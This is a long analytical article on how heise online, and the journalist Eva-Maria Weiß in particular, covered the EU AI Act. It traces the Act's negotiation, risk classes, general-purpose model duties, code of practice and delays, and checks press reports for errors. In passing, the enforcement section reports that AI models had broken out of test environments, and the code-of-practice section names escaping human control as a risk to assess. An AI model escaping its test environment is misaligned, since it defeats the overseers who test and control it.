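# Eva-Maria Weiß's reporting on the EU AI Act for heise online

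## Weiß, heise online and the law being reported

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties apply in stages. Bergt (2026) reported in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*, an article for the Berlin newspaper taz, that more of them took effect in August 2026 but that the EU has postponed important ones.

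The Act is a regulation, so it applies in all 27 member states without national legislation. It also applies to companies outside the EU. According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, it covers any public or commercial actor whose AI system is on sale in the EU or affects people there. The Act exempts private use, purely military systems, and research on systems that are not yet on the market.

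Eva-Maria Weiß is a journalist who writes for heise online, a German technology news site that draws on the staff of several specialist titles, including the computer magazines c't and iX. On its page for advertisers, heise online describes itself as the leading medium for high-tech news in the German-speaking area and reports about 31.6 million visits. It also cites the 2026 edition of the LAE, a survey of decision-makers in German business and government, in which the site gained 31,000 users among business decision-makers. These figures are meant to attract advertisers and should be read with some caution, but they indicate that the site's readers are IT professionals and managers who buy software. Many of them work for what the AI Act calls "deployers", organisations that use an AI system under their own responsibility, so reporting on the Act partly concerns these readers' own duties.

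### What Weiß has signed

*AI in the inbox*, a Mastodon repost of heise teasers, includes one about OpenAI with the credit "Analysis by Eva-Maria Weiß". Its headline is about self-preferencing, which is when a company favours its own services on a platform it controls, and likens OpenAI's conduct to that of Meta and Google. The teaser adds that those two face a possible break-up over their monopolies. The teaser is undated, but a neighbouring notice for April events ahead of a 2025 heise conference points to early 2025. Weiß has therefore written about the market power of American AI companies, in a format that leaves room for the writer's judgement. The teaser doesn't mention the AI Act.

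No AI Act article under Weiß's byline has come to light, either on the 2021 proposal or on any later stage of the law. She may still have covered it, since heise's newsrooms publish seven days a week and some of their stories circulate without an author's name. One example is heise online's *EU-Kommission an KI-Firmen* (2026), an unsigned Mastodon post of 12 September 2026 about the Commission's first steps towards AI companies after models had broken out of test environments. The initials at the foot of a heise article do not settle authorship either, because they may belong to the editor who handled the text. Because authorship is uncertain, heise's general coverage does not show what Weiß thinks of the Act.

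### How the law came about

Three institutions make most EU law. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The European Parliament, elected by voters, and the Council, made up of national ministers, each work out their own amendments, and both must then approve the same text. Their negotiators work out that text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. These are closed to the public, so journalists depend on leaked drafts, position papers and what participants choose to tell them.

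The German government votes on EU laws in the Council, where a law like the AI Act needs the support of at least 15 member states that together hold 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany has a little under a fifth of that population, so it cannot block a law alone but can do so with a few other large states. Its position on a draft is therefore news outside Germany too.

A research paper by the Bundestag, the German parliament, traces the AI Act to Ursula von der Leyen's political guidelines for the 2019–2024 Commission, in which she promised legislation on the human and ethical aspects of AI. Until then the EU had relied on soft law, meaning guidelines without legal force. A White Paper with policy options followed on 19 February 2020, and the Commission published its draft of the Act on 21 April 2021. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union (AI Act)* (2024),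 a guide by the law firm Orrick, the aim was a uniform legal framework for the member states.

The institutions then changed the draft, including its definition of "AI system". Michael Beurskens, a law professor at the University of Passau, compares the versions in a lecture, *Regulierung künstlicher Intelligenz* (Beurskens, 2024). The Commission's 2021 draft defined AI as software built with one of the techniques listed in an annex. The Council dropped the annex and described a system with elements of autonomy that "infers" how to reach a set of goals, by machine learning or by logic- and knowledge-based methods. The Parliament preferred a "machine-based system" with varying degrees of autonomy and "explicit or implicit" goals. The final text combines the Parliament's wording on machines, autonomy and goals with the Council's verb "infers", and adds that a system may adapt after deployment.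 An article about the Act therefore has to be checked against the version that existed on the day the article appeared.

The Parliament and the Council reached a political deal on 9 December 2023, after long disputes over general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and over biometric surveillance by the police. The Parliament voted for the text in March 2024 and the Council in May. *AI Act*, an overview by the Austrian regulator RTR, puts the length of the negotiations at "a good three years".

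### Regulating uses by risk

The Commission's 2021 draft regulates what people do with AI and largely leaves the technology itself alone. *Der Artificial Intelligence Act der EU* (Müller, 2022), an early legal analysis of the proposal, opens with everyday cases: companies checking a customer's credit, software assessing job applications, search engines, and forecasts of whether a prisoner will reoffend. These can all use similar statistical methods, but some errors do more harm than others. A wrong credit score can keep someone from getting a flat, whereas a poor search result wastes a few seconds. The Act therefore sorts uses into four classes, with stricter rules for the more dangerous ones.

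| Class | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Rating people by their social behaviour | Ban |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among others |
| Limited risk | A deepfake video | Duty to disclose that AI made or altered it |
| Minimal risk | Translation software | No duties specific to the class |

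Most systems belong in the bottom row. The Bundesnetzagentur puts it plainly: most AI poses no risk or a minimal one.

During the negotiations, the number of prohibited practices grew from four in the Commission's draft to eight in the final Act. The ban on social scoring, which originally applied only to public authorities, now also covers private companies. The additions include a ban on building face-recognition databases by collecting pictures from the internet without a specific target, and a ban, with narrow exceptions, on inferring emotions at work or in education.

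Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the field in which it is used. The fields Beurskens lists include critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and the courts. Under Article 6 of the final Act, however, a system in one of these fields does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it has no material influence on the decision. The provider makes that assessment itself, documents it and registers the system. A press report that says "AI in hiring is high-risk" is therefore correct as a rule of thumb, though some hiring products are exempt.

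General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because a model that can write both poems and job rejections has no single use to classify. The 2021 draft had no rules for them. The final Act sets separate duties for their providers, which the EU's AI Office supervises. These duties were one of the main points of dispute in the last months of the negotiations.

### Position, explanation, opinion

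Articles about a law mix reported positions, explanations and opinions. If a company calls a rule unworkable, the journalist's job is to report accurately that it did. A journalist who explains a rule is responsible for the content of the explanation, which anyone can check against the legal text. An opinion is the writer's own judgement and can't be checked that way.

heise marks the difference in part through its web addresses and labels. The slides by Beurskens contain two heise links side by side. One is under "news" and concerns EU plans to make ChatGPT and similar services pay for copyrighted material. The other is under "meinung", German for opinion, and its headline begins with the word "Kommentar" and warns that ChatGPT may face the end in the EU. Neither link shows an author. A reader who met the second headline without its label could easily take a columnist's prediction for a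 report about the law. "Analysis", the label on Weiß's OpenAI piece, sits somewhere between the two: it promises facts, but the writer may draw conclusions from them.

Labels do not catch all judgement, because it also enters news items through the choice of speakers and verbs. The headline of heise online's September 2026 post has the Commission telling AI companies, in quotation marks, to get their house in order. This reads as a report of the Commission's position, but only the article itself can show whether an official used those words or an editor condensed a drier statement.

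To analyse an article, it helps to ask whom the journalist quotes, what the journalist asserts without attribution, and whether the side under criticism gets to reply. The answers don't measure bias directly. A short item about a company's announcement will naturally quote the company, and the pattern across many articles by one writer counts for much more than any single article.

Without an AI Act article by Weiß to examine, this section uses a heise news item by another journalist, Dorothee Wiegand. Her July 2025 article, *Meta opposes the EU's AI plans*, covers Meta's refusal that month to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Wiegand quotes one person, Meta's chief global affairs officer Joel Kaplan, who complains in a LinkedIn post that the code hampers European innovation, slows the development of advanced models and limits opportunities for start-ups.

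Wiegand's unattributed statements show no clear sympathy for either side. Wiegand calls Meta's openness about the conflict "a remarkable step" and its stance "confrontational", and says other companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, welcome the code "at least officially", a phrase that casts some doubt on their sincerity. But Wiegand also writes that the providers "will be hit with the full force of the regulation", which presents the law as a blow and is close to how the industry talks about it.

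Wiegand includes no direct reply from the Commission to Kaplan's charge of legal uncertainty, but does summarise the code's provisions, including transparent documentation of models, and notes that the EU had turned down the companies' request for a delay. Leaving out a reply is ordinary in a four-minute news item and is weak evidence of a slant.

The explanation of the law is the weaker part of the article. Wiegand writes that the labelling duty for AI-generated content, Article 50 of the Act, applies from 2 August 2025, and treats it as the chapter on general-purpose models. The separate chapter on those models did take effect on that date, but Article 50 fell under the Act's general starting date a year later. Bergt was still presenting watermarks for AI images as new at the end of July 2026. Wiegand also places simple chatbots in the minimal-risk class, although Article 50 requires providers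 to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. These errors are not evidence of bias for or against the law.

According to a note under the article, heise published it first in German and then translated it "with technical assistance" and an editorial review. Kaplan's English post has therefore been translated into German and back, and the tone of a phrase like "hit with the full force" may come from the translation. The English version is enough to judge who gets quoted and who gets to reply, but judging the journalist's choice of words requires the German one.

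## Rules for foundation models: the 2023 negotiations and the final text

In 2023, the hardest question for negotiators was whether the AI Act should impose duties on the companies that train large AI models or only on those that use the models for a particular purpose. Other outlets covered this dispute closely, but there is no known article about it under Weiß's byline.

### Models and the systems built on them

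A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021, and it was still standard during the 2023 negotiations. The final Act instead uses "general-purpose AI model" (GPAI model) for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. A GPAI system is a product that is based on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. According to World Law Group's *Germany* (2024), a legal briefing on the Act, models such as GPT-4 carry a particular responsibility because so many downstream systems may depend on them.

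ChatGPT is a system with a chat window, user accounts and filters, and GPT-4 is a model it runs on. A law that covers only applications applies to ChatGPT but not to GPT-4, even though other products also use GPT-4 and a flaw in the model can appear in all of them. In an expert statement to the Bundestag, Muller says that AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two programs that let a language model work through tasks on its own, are built on the same family of models.

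The gap matters most for companies that build on these models. Suppose a small software firm uses GPT-4 to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is a high-risk system, so the firm is responsible for its accuracy and its data. But only OpenAI knows what went into GPT-4's training, and unless it has a duty to share that information, the firm depends on what OpenAI chooses to disclose. However, OpenAI cannot foresee every use of its model, and requiring it to prepare for all of them would be expensive and partly pointless.

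Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* traces the drafts' step-by-step move towards rules for models through the Council, whose presidency rotates among the member states. Under the French presidency in 2022, the Council's draft imposed certain duties on general-purpose AI that might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency then proposed that such AI should meet all the duties of high-risk systems. In June 2023 the Parliament went further with a new Article 28b, which added the term "foundation model" to the text and set duties for these models whatever their risk category. According to Muller, other proposals would have excluded general-purpose AI from the Act altogether.

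### What the companies wanted

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, toured Europe in May 2023, while the Parliament was settling its position. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023), published by TIME on 24 May, reported that Altman had told reporters in London that the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the planned rules. The next day Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for industry, answered on Twitter that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, also used the word blackmail. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

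News outlets disagreed about whether Altman had threatened to leave Europe. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) presents his remark as a threat and the tweet as a U-turn. The Decoder's *AI overregulation* (2023) says that Altman "was just stating the obvious" and that OpenAI never meant to leave a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. Altman's wording was conditional, which favours the milder reading. But the condition concerned the content of a law still under negotiation, and such a statement puts pressure on legislators whether or not the speaker plans to act on it.

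Better evidence of what OpenAI wanted came a month later, when *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used European Commission documents to show that the company had worked to weaken the Act while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The Parliament's text later included some of the changes OpenAI had sought. This does not prove that OpenAI caused them, since other companies and some legislators wanted similar changes.

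Resistance also came from Europe. At the end of June 2023, more than 150 managers from companies including Siemens, Renault and Heineken warned in an open letter that the Parliament's version would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, start-ups that trained their own models and had a direct interest in the outcome, also opposed strict rules for foundation models. Mistral had the better political connections, because Cédric O, France's state secretary for digital affairs until 2022, advised the company.

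Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reports that 66 percent of the meetings on AI held by members of the European Parliament in 2023 were with corporate interests, up from 56 percent in 2019–22. For high-level Commission officials the share was 86 percent. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in one day. The article is a polemic against the lobbying, and meetings measure access rather than influence. Some contact with industry is also unavoidable when officials write technical rules, but an 86 percent share left few Commission meetings for anyone else.

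### The joint paper of November 2023

On 10 November the trilogue broke down over foundation models. Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for them. About a week later the three governments explained why in a non-paper, an informal document that states use to test a position.

Germany, France and Italy started from the principle that the AI Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology. Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* summarises their view that the risks lie in how people use AI systems. This position followed the Commission's original draft and was close to what OpenAI had argued about GPT-3. It works well where the harm depends on the setting, but badly where the fault is in the model and the user can neither see nor repair it, as with the hiring firm whose tool is built on GPT-4.

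The governments also objected to what they called untested norms. Table.Media (2023), a German news service that obtained the non-paper, reported that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for an interim period instead. One earlier idea was to make a code binding only on the largest providers, which were mostly American. According to The Decoder, the three governments feared this would reduce trust in smaller European providers, because customers might think a company outside the code was less safe. They therefore wanted the same rules for large and small providers.

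That worry is reasonable, but it does not justify voluntary rules. If customers trust a provider more when it follows strict rules, binding rules for everyone would serve small European firms just as well, apart from the cost of compliance. That cost was the stronger argument, since a start-up has fewer lawyers and engineers to spare than Google. But lighter rules for small providers would have dealt with it, and the three governments had just rejected that kind of distinction.

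Instead of facing statutory duties, developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The "mandatory" code would bind only the companies that chose to sign it. There would be no sanctions at first, though the governments left open a system of penalties if companies later broke the code.

News outlets covered this story accurately but with different emphases. Table.Media wrote in its headline that Berlin, Paris and Rome "only want self-commitment", while Digital Watch wrote that the governments had reached "consensus" on mandatory self-regulation. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit, published an extract of a report by the Brussels news site Euractiv (2023) and mentioned the lack of sanctions in its own headline. Someone who read only Digital Watch's headline would probably expect stricter rules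 than someone who read either of the other two.

### Objections and the German position

The Parliament's negotiators gained a new argument against voluntary codes of conduct when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November. The company with the best-known model had seemed stable, but within days nobody could say who would run it. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, concluded that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders", in a Reuters report that Fortune published as *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023). The objection is fair because new management can drop its predecessors' promises, though the dismissal is not evidence that a model is dangerous.

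In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the researcher Jascha Bareis also criticised both the three governments and the lobbying by large technology companies. Experts told ITPro, for *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, that they expected friction with EU legislators that could throw the Act into disarray. At the end of November, Germany's data protection authorities opposed their own government by calling for rules on foundation models, Table.Media reported.

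German industry was calmer about the deadlock. On 23 November, during the debate about a possible delay, Ralf Wintergerst, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, called for thoroughness before speed (Bitkom, 2023). He pointed to the EU's data protection regulation, which he said still caused legal uncertainty after five years. However, the European elections were due in June 2024, and a law not adopted before the Parliament's term ended would have gone to new members who might have wanted something else.

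Within the German government, the ministries for economic affairs and for justice were jointly responsible for the Act. Volker Wissing, the digital minister and a member of the liberal FDP, was one of the most vocal critics of rules for models and welcomed the agreement with Paris and Rome. The Economy Ministry publicly took the same position, that the law should govern the use of AI and not AI itself, so the joint paper is not evidence of a split between ministries. After the Act entered into force, Wissing called it important but said that some provisions went too far and that start-ups did not want to employ lawyers, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing*, which carries a German Press Agency report.

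### The December compromise

Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, sought a compromise. At a press briefing on 7 December, while the trilogue was still running, the law professor Philipp Hacker said that the negotiators seemed to have found one on foundation models and that the Act was in better shape than anyone had expected two days earlier. He traced the compromise to a Spanish proposal of 28 November (Science Media Center, 2023). *Take-Aways (AI)*, published by datenrecht.ch, describes a two-tier result, with transparency duties for all models and additional duties to test those with what the negotiators called systemic risk and reduce the risks found.

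In the deal, the Parliament kept statutory duties on the models themselves, and its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists the safeguards for general-purpose AI first. The three governments limited the heavier duties to a small group of models, but they lost on the principle that the law should cover only applications.

Early summaries of the deal can differ from the final Act. *Analyse des Durchbruchs beim Trilog des AI Act* (2023), a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists an obligation to disclose training data for all general-purpose models. The final Act requires only a public summary of the content used for training, detailed enough to be useful to copyright holders. The negotiators had agreed on principles and left much of the wording to technical meetings. According to Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023), it was also unclear two days after the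 deal what Germany would do.

Germany agreed to the text at the end of January 2024, and the member states' ambassadors approved it unanimously on 2 February. One expert at a Science Media Center (2024) briefing in late January called the text far from perfect but better than no rules, and judged its minimum requirements for foundation models to be narrow and fairly proportionate. The briefing also included criticism of the cost of compliance.

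### The duties in the final text

The Act adopted in 2024 has a separate chapter on GPAI models. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from some of the basic duties, unless the model presents a systemic risk.

| Duty of the provider | GPAI model | Open-source GPAI model | GPAI model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
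| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

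The second row addresses the hiring firm's problem. OpenAI has to tell the firm enough about GPT-4's capabilities and limits for the firm to meet its own duties, though OpenAI may protect its trade secrets. Unlike a code without initial sanctions, the Act lets the Commission fine GPAI providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in much of the academic debate. The paper *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* uses the term for the concentration of power in a few wealthy companies and for social disruption. In the Act it means a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be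 able to spread at scale through products built on the model, and market power alone does not meet the definition. One example in the Act's recitals is help with developing chemical or biological weapons.

The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. Engineers estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, by the number of tokens, the word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens:

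6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25

The threshold's main advantage is that a provider can calculate the computing effort before training begins. But computing effort only approximates capability, and better methods produce stronger models with less of it. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it, and lets a provider above it argue that its model does not present a systemic risk. The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, though Dataconomy treats it as the EU's definition in an article that counts GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models above it.

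heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a report on the Council's approval of the Act which cannot be attributed to Weiß, gets the two tiers right: limited requirements such as transparency for ordinary GPAI models, stricter ones for those with systemic risk. It is less reliable on the risk classes. Directly after a sentence on the conditions for high-risk systems, it gives social scoring and the manipulation of behaviour as examples, so that they appear to be uses a company could get approved. The Act bans both, within limits. The article also runs together two separate bans, on predicting crime by profiling and on sorting people by race or religion from biometric data.

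heise online commented on the lobbying in a single sentence, writing without attribution that covering general-purpose AI in the Act ran against the interests of Google, Microsoft and similar companies. This description of what large American providers wanted is consistent with the documents on OpenAI's lobbying. But the sentence mentions only American companies, although the German government and the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha had also opposed statutory rules for foundation models in November 2023.

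## The code of practice, the staged duties and the pressure to delay them

Journalists who cover the AI Act often write that a rule "comes into force" when they mean something else. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, which made it valid law but did not yet require companies to change anything. Its duties start to apply on later dates, and a company that ignores one from then on is breaking the law. Authorities can enforce a duty only once they have the power to investigate and fine, which can take another year or more. The code of practice of July 2025 is voluntary.

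Lawyers and officials also use these terms loosely. *Another milestone towards the full applicability of the AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Noerr, states that further provisions "come into force from 2 August 2025", although they had been in force for a year and were only beginning to apply. This does little harm when the date is right, but several reports gave the wrong date. None of the known heise articles on the code, the timetable or the calls for delay carries Weiß's byline.

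### When duties apply and when fines begin

The timetable below includes the changes that the EU made in July 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they use | None yet |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for newly released GPAI models | Possible for banned practices, not yet for GPAI providers |
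| 2 August 2026 | Duties to label deepfakes and mark AI-generated content | The Commission can now fine GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models released before 2 August 2025 | Possible from this date for these models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Possible from this date |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys | Possible from this date |

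Suppose a company released one GPAI model in June 2025 and another in September 2025. The June model was on the market before the GPAI duties began, so the company has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. The September model had to comply from the day of its release, but the Commission could not fine GPAI providers until 2 August 2026, about eleven months later.

If the company has a worldwide annual turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million, because the limit is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure is the higher one only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. In a German article of May 2025, another law firm, Latham & Watkins (2025), gave both figures but did not say that the higher one applies. The firm also dated the duty to disclose deepfakes to August 2025, a year too early, and Wiegand made the same mistake two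 months later.

*Neue EU-Regeln für KI treten in Kraft* (2025), a news agency report in the Berlin newspaper Junge Welt, wrongly said that the authorities would not check newly released models until August 2027. That deadline applies to older models. Relying on this report, the provider of the September model would have expected an extra year that it did not have. HmbBfDI (2025), Hamburg's data protection authority, had already explained two days earlier that the duties covered all GPAI models released after 2 August, and Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) had given both dates in mid-July.

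heise online came closer. Its July 2025 article on the code, heise online's *AI regulation*, dates the documentation duty to "the second half of August 2025", about two weeks late, but correctly rules out sanctions before August 2026. An article from that summer that has the high-risk duties starting in August 2026 is not wrong either, because this was the law until July 2026.

### The code of practice

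The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts had drafted it, and more than 1,400 companies, researchers, rightsholders and civil society groups took part, according to Verfassungsblog. The Act had set 2 May as the deadline. heise online called the code "a few weeks late", though the delay was about ten weeks.

The Act obliges providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, for example, but hardly explains how. As Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, put it in a briefing for the European Parliament, the code details how to implement the Act's GPAI obligations. It has three chapters:

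- **Transparency:** Providers fill in a form on how and when they built a model, with which data and with what use of resources.
- **Copyright:** Signatories undertake not to collect training data from piracy sites, to respect rightsholders' objections to the use of their works, and to limit outputs that infringe copyright.
- **Safety and security:** This chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Providers must examine whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable cyberattacks, manipulate people harmfully or escape human control. They must also look for other systemic risks.

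heise online gives a much longer list of possible risks, including fake nude images, discriminatory content and poor health advice. This makes the safety chapter seem broader than its fixed core, but the duty to look for further risks is real, and it was the main complaint of Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management board. Dehmel told heise that there were often hardly any established methods for assessing vaguely defined risks to society and fundamental rights, which created "new legal uncertainty". The objection has some force, since a provider cannot easily prove that it has looked for everything. A closed list would be simpler to follow, but it would soon be out of date.

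The law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) says the code of practice is not binding and brings no presumption of conformity, so an authority need not assume that a company following it complies with the Act. The European Commission, however, tells providers that they can rely on the safety chapter to meet their duties. Both are correct, because signing gives a company a recognised way to show compliance, but the Commission can still find its measures inadequate. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must find its own way to show that it meets them.

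In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had opposed strict statutory rules in 2023, also signed. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

Google criticised the code even as it announced that it would sign. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company Alphabet, warned that the Act and the code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", Kroet (2025) reported for the broadcaster Euronews. Walker objected in particular to departures from EU copyright law and to steps that slow approvals.

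### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Wiegand reported Joel Kaplan's objection that the code would harm innovation. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) also quotes his legal argument that the code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". If true, this would be a good reason not to sign a voluntary text, but not to ignore the Act. Twelve days later, Meta was still the only American technology giant to have refused, according to Kroet.

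Wiegand wrote that it was unclear what the refusal would mean for Meta's access to the European market. The refusal changes little legally, because Meta can offer its models in the EU if it meets the Act's duties by means other than the code.

The company's objections went beyond the code. On 26 June 2025, three weeks before Kaplan's post, Meta's German subsidiary declared in the Bundestag's lobby register that it wanted a pause in the implementation of the AI Act. In the entry, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025), it also asks for closer alignment with EU law on copyright and online platforms. The entry is better evidence of Meta's aims than a LinkedIn post, because the register exists to disclose what companies want from German politicians.

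Meta did sign a separate code on marking AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had joined that code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. About half of them were small or recently founded companies.

### The letter from European companies

On 3 July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies and associations asked the Commission to suspend the AI Act for two years. They included managers from Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral and Siemens Energy. An unsigned heise online report, *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*, quotes their complaint about "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". They feared for European AI developers and for the ability of all industries to use AI on the scale that global competition requires. They pointed out that important guidelines and standards were still missing.

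The missing standards were the companies' best argument. A harmonised standard turns a general legal duty, such as "appropriate accuracy", into technical requirements, and a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which the code does not provide. Without standards, a manufacturer might build a costly testing process and later find that the standard requires a different one. But this was an argument for delaying the high-risk duties. The signatories also wanted to suspend the GPAI duties, for which the Commission published the code a week later.

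Consumer and digital rights groups, including the European consumer organisation BEUC and the network EDRi, opposed weakening or delaying the Act. They argued that people would continue to face AI decisions about jobs or credit without the promised protection. The Act's transitional rules strengthen this argument, because a postponement also increases the number of exempt systems. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale shortly before the postponed date and stays largely unchanged can therefore remain outside the rules for years.

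heise online gives the companies most of the space and quotes no consumer or rights group. It does report the position of Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, who would consider a delay only if a relevant code was not ready in time. The opening is a little misleading. It describes the earlier lobbying against the Act as mainly the work of large American companies, yet the last paragraph recalls the European managers' letter of 2023.

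The Commission rejected the request the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters there would be no pause and no grace period. After the code appeared, heise online judged a general postponement even less likely but thought individual rules with later dates might be discussed again. This forecast was good, as the GPAI duties began on schedule in August and the Commission proposed in November to delay the high-risk duties.

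### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. KAN's *Proposed amendments to the AI Act*, a notice from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, attributes the delay in the high-risk duties to the unpublished standards. The Commission wanted these duties to start once it had confirmed that the necessary standards and other support were available, or by a latest possible date if they were not. The final regulation sets fixed dates, which companies can plan for even though the standards may not be ready by then.

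*EU Delays 'High Risk' AI Rules to 2027 After Tech Pushback*, in the Greek newspaper To Vima, presents the plan as a response to pressure from large technology companies. A Commission official quoted there replied that "simplification is not deregulation". The two explanations are compatible, because the standards were late and companies had also lobbied for a delay. The headline is less accurate, because in November 2025 the delay was only a proposal and companies still had to assume that the high-risk duties would start on 2 August 2026.

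The amendment became law in July 2026, just in time to postpone the duties for uses such as hiring by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12. The companies had asked for a 24-month delay and a pause in the GPAI duties, but got neither. Industry still has complaints about the Act. In *Verordnung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, an interview in the regional newspaper MOZ, Janis Hecker of Bitkom calls legal uncertainty the Act's biggest problem.

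### The German government

At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission's proposal, the German and French governments called for the high-risk duties to be postponed by 12 months. This demand was more limited than their joint paper of November 2023, which had opposed statutory duties for foundation models as such, and much more limited than the companies' letter.

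The German government was also late in deciding which authorities would enforce the Act, which each member state had to do by 2 August 2025. heise online reported the digital ministry's announcement that it could not meet the deadline after the change of government. In the same article, a Green member of the Bundestag warned that delays would only add to legal uncertainty. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the Bundestag passed the implementing law on 11 June 2026, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, agreed on 10 July, and the law took effect on 29 July, almost a year after the deadline.

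Because of the delay, Germany had no authority with a clear mandate to impose fines under the Act until the end of July 2026. The Act had provided for fines since August 2025, and its ban on inferring emotions at work, for example, had applied since February 2025. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) had opened an advice service on the Act for companies in July 2025, a year before it could enforce the Act.

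The Federal Network Agency is now the main German supervisor, but not the only one. In an example from Taylor Wessing (2026), the financial regulator BaFin supervises the AI a bank uses for lending, while the agency supervises the AI in the bank's personnel department. If both systems run on the same language model, the EU's AI Office is also involved, because it supervises the model. This division is logical, since the regulators know their own sectors, but a bank may need to deal with two authorities about very similar software.

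### Enforcement in 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the GPAI duties. It can demand documents, test models, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. After models had broken out of test environments, the Commission took its first steps towards AI companies, heise online reported on 12 September.

Other outlets used stronger words. The Austrian news site Heute published *EU droht KI-Firmen mit harten Strafen* ("EU threatens AI companies with harsh penalties", 2026), adding that OpenAI and others face bans if they do not get their models under control. This describes the Commission's powers correctly, but a warning is an early step, and the Commission has to hear a company before it can fine it. In *Regeln in Europa* (2026), an overview from the same month, the Stuttgarter Zeitung calls the rules "EU shackles" in the headline, which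 is the industry's view of them, and then asks whether they will work.

The Commission is not known to have fined any GPAI provider as of early December 2026. It has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and EU investigations of large technology companies often take years, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of how strict it will be.
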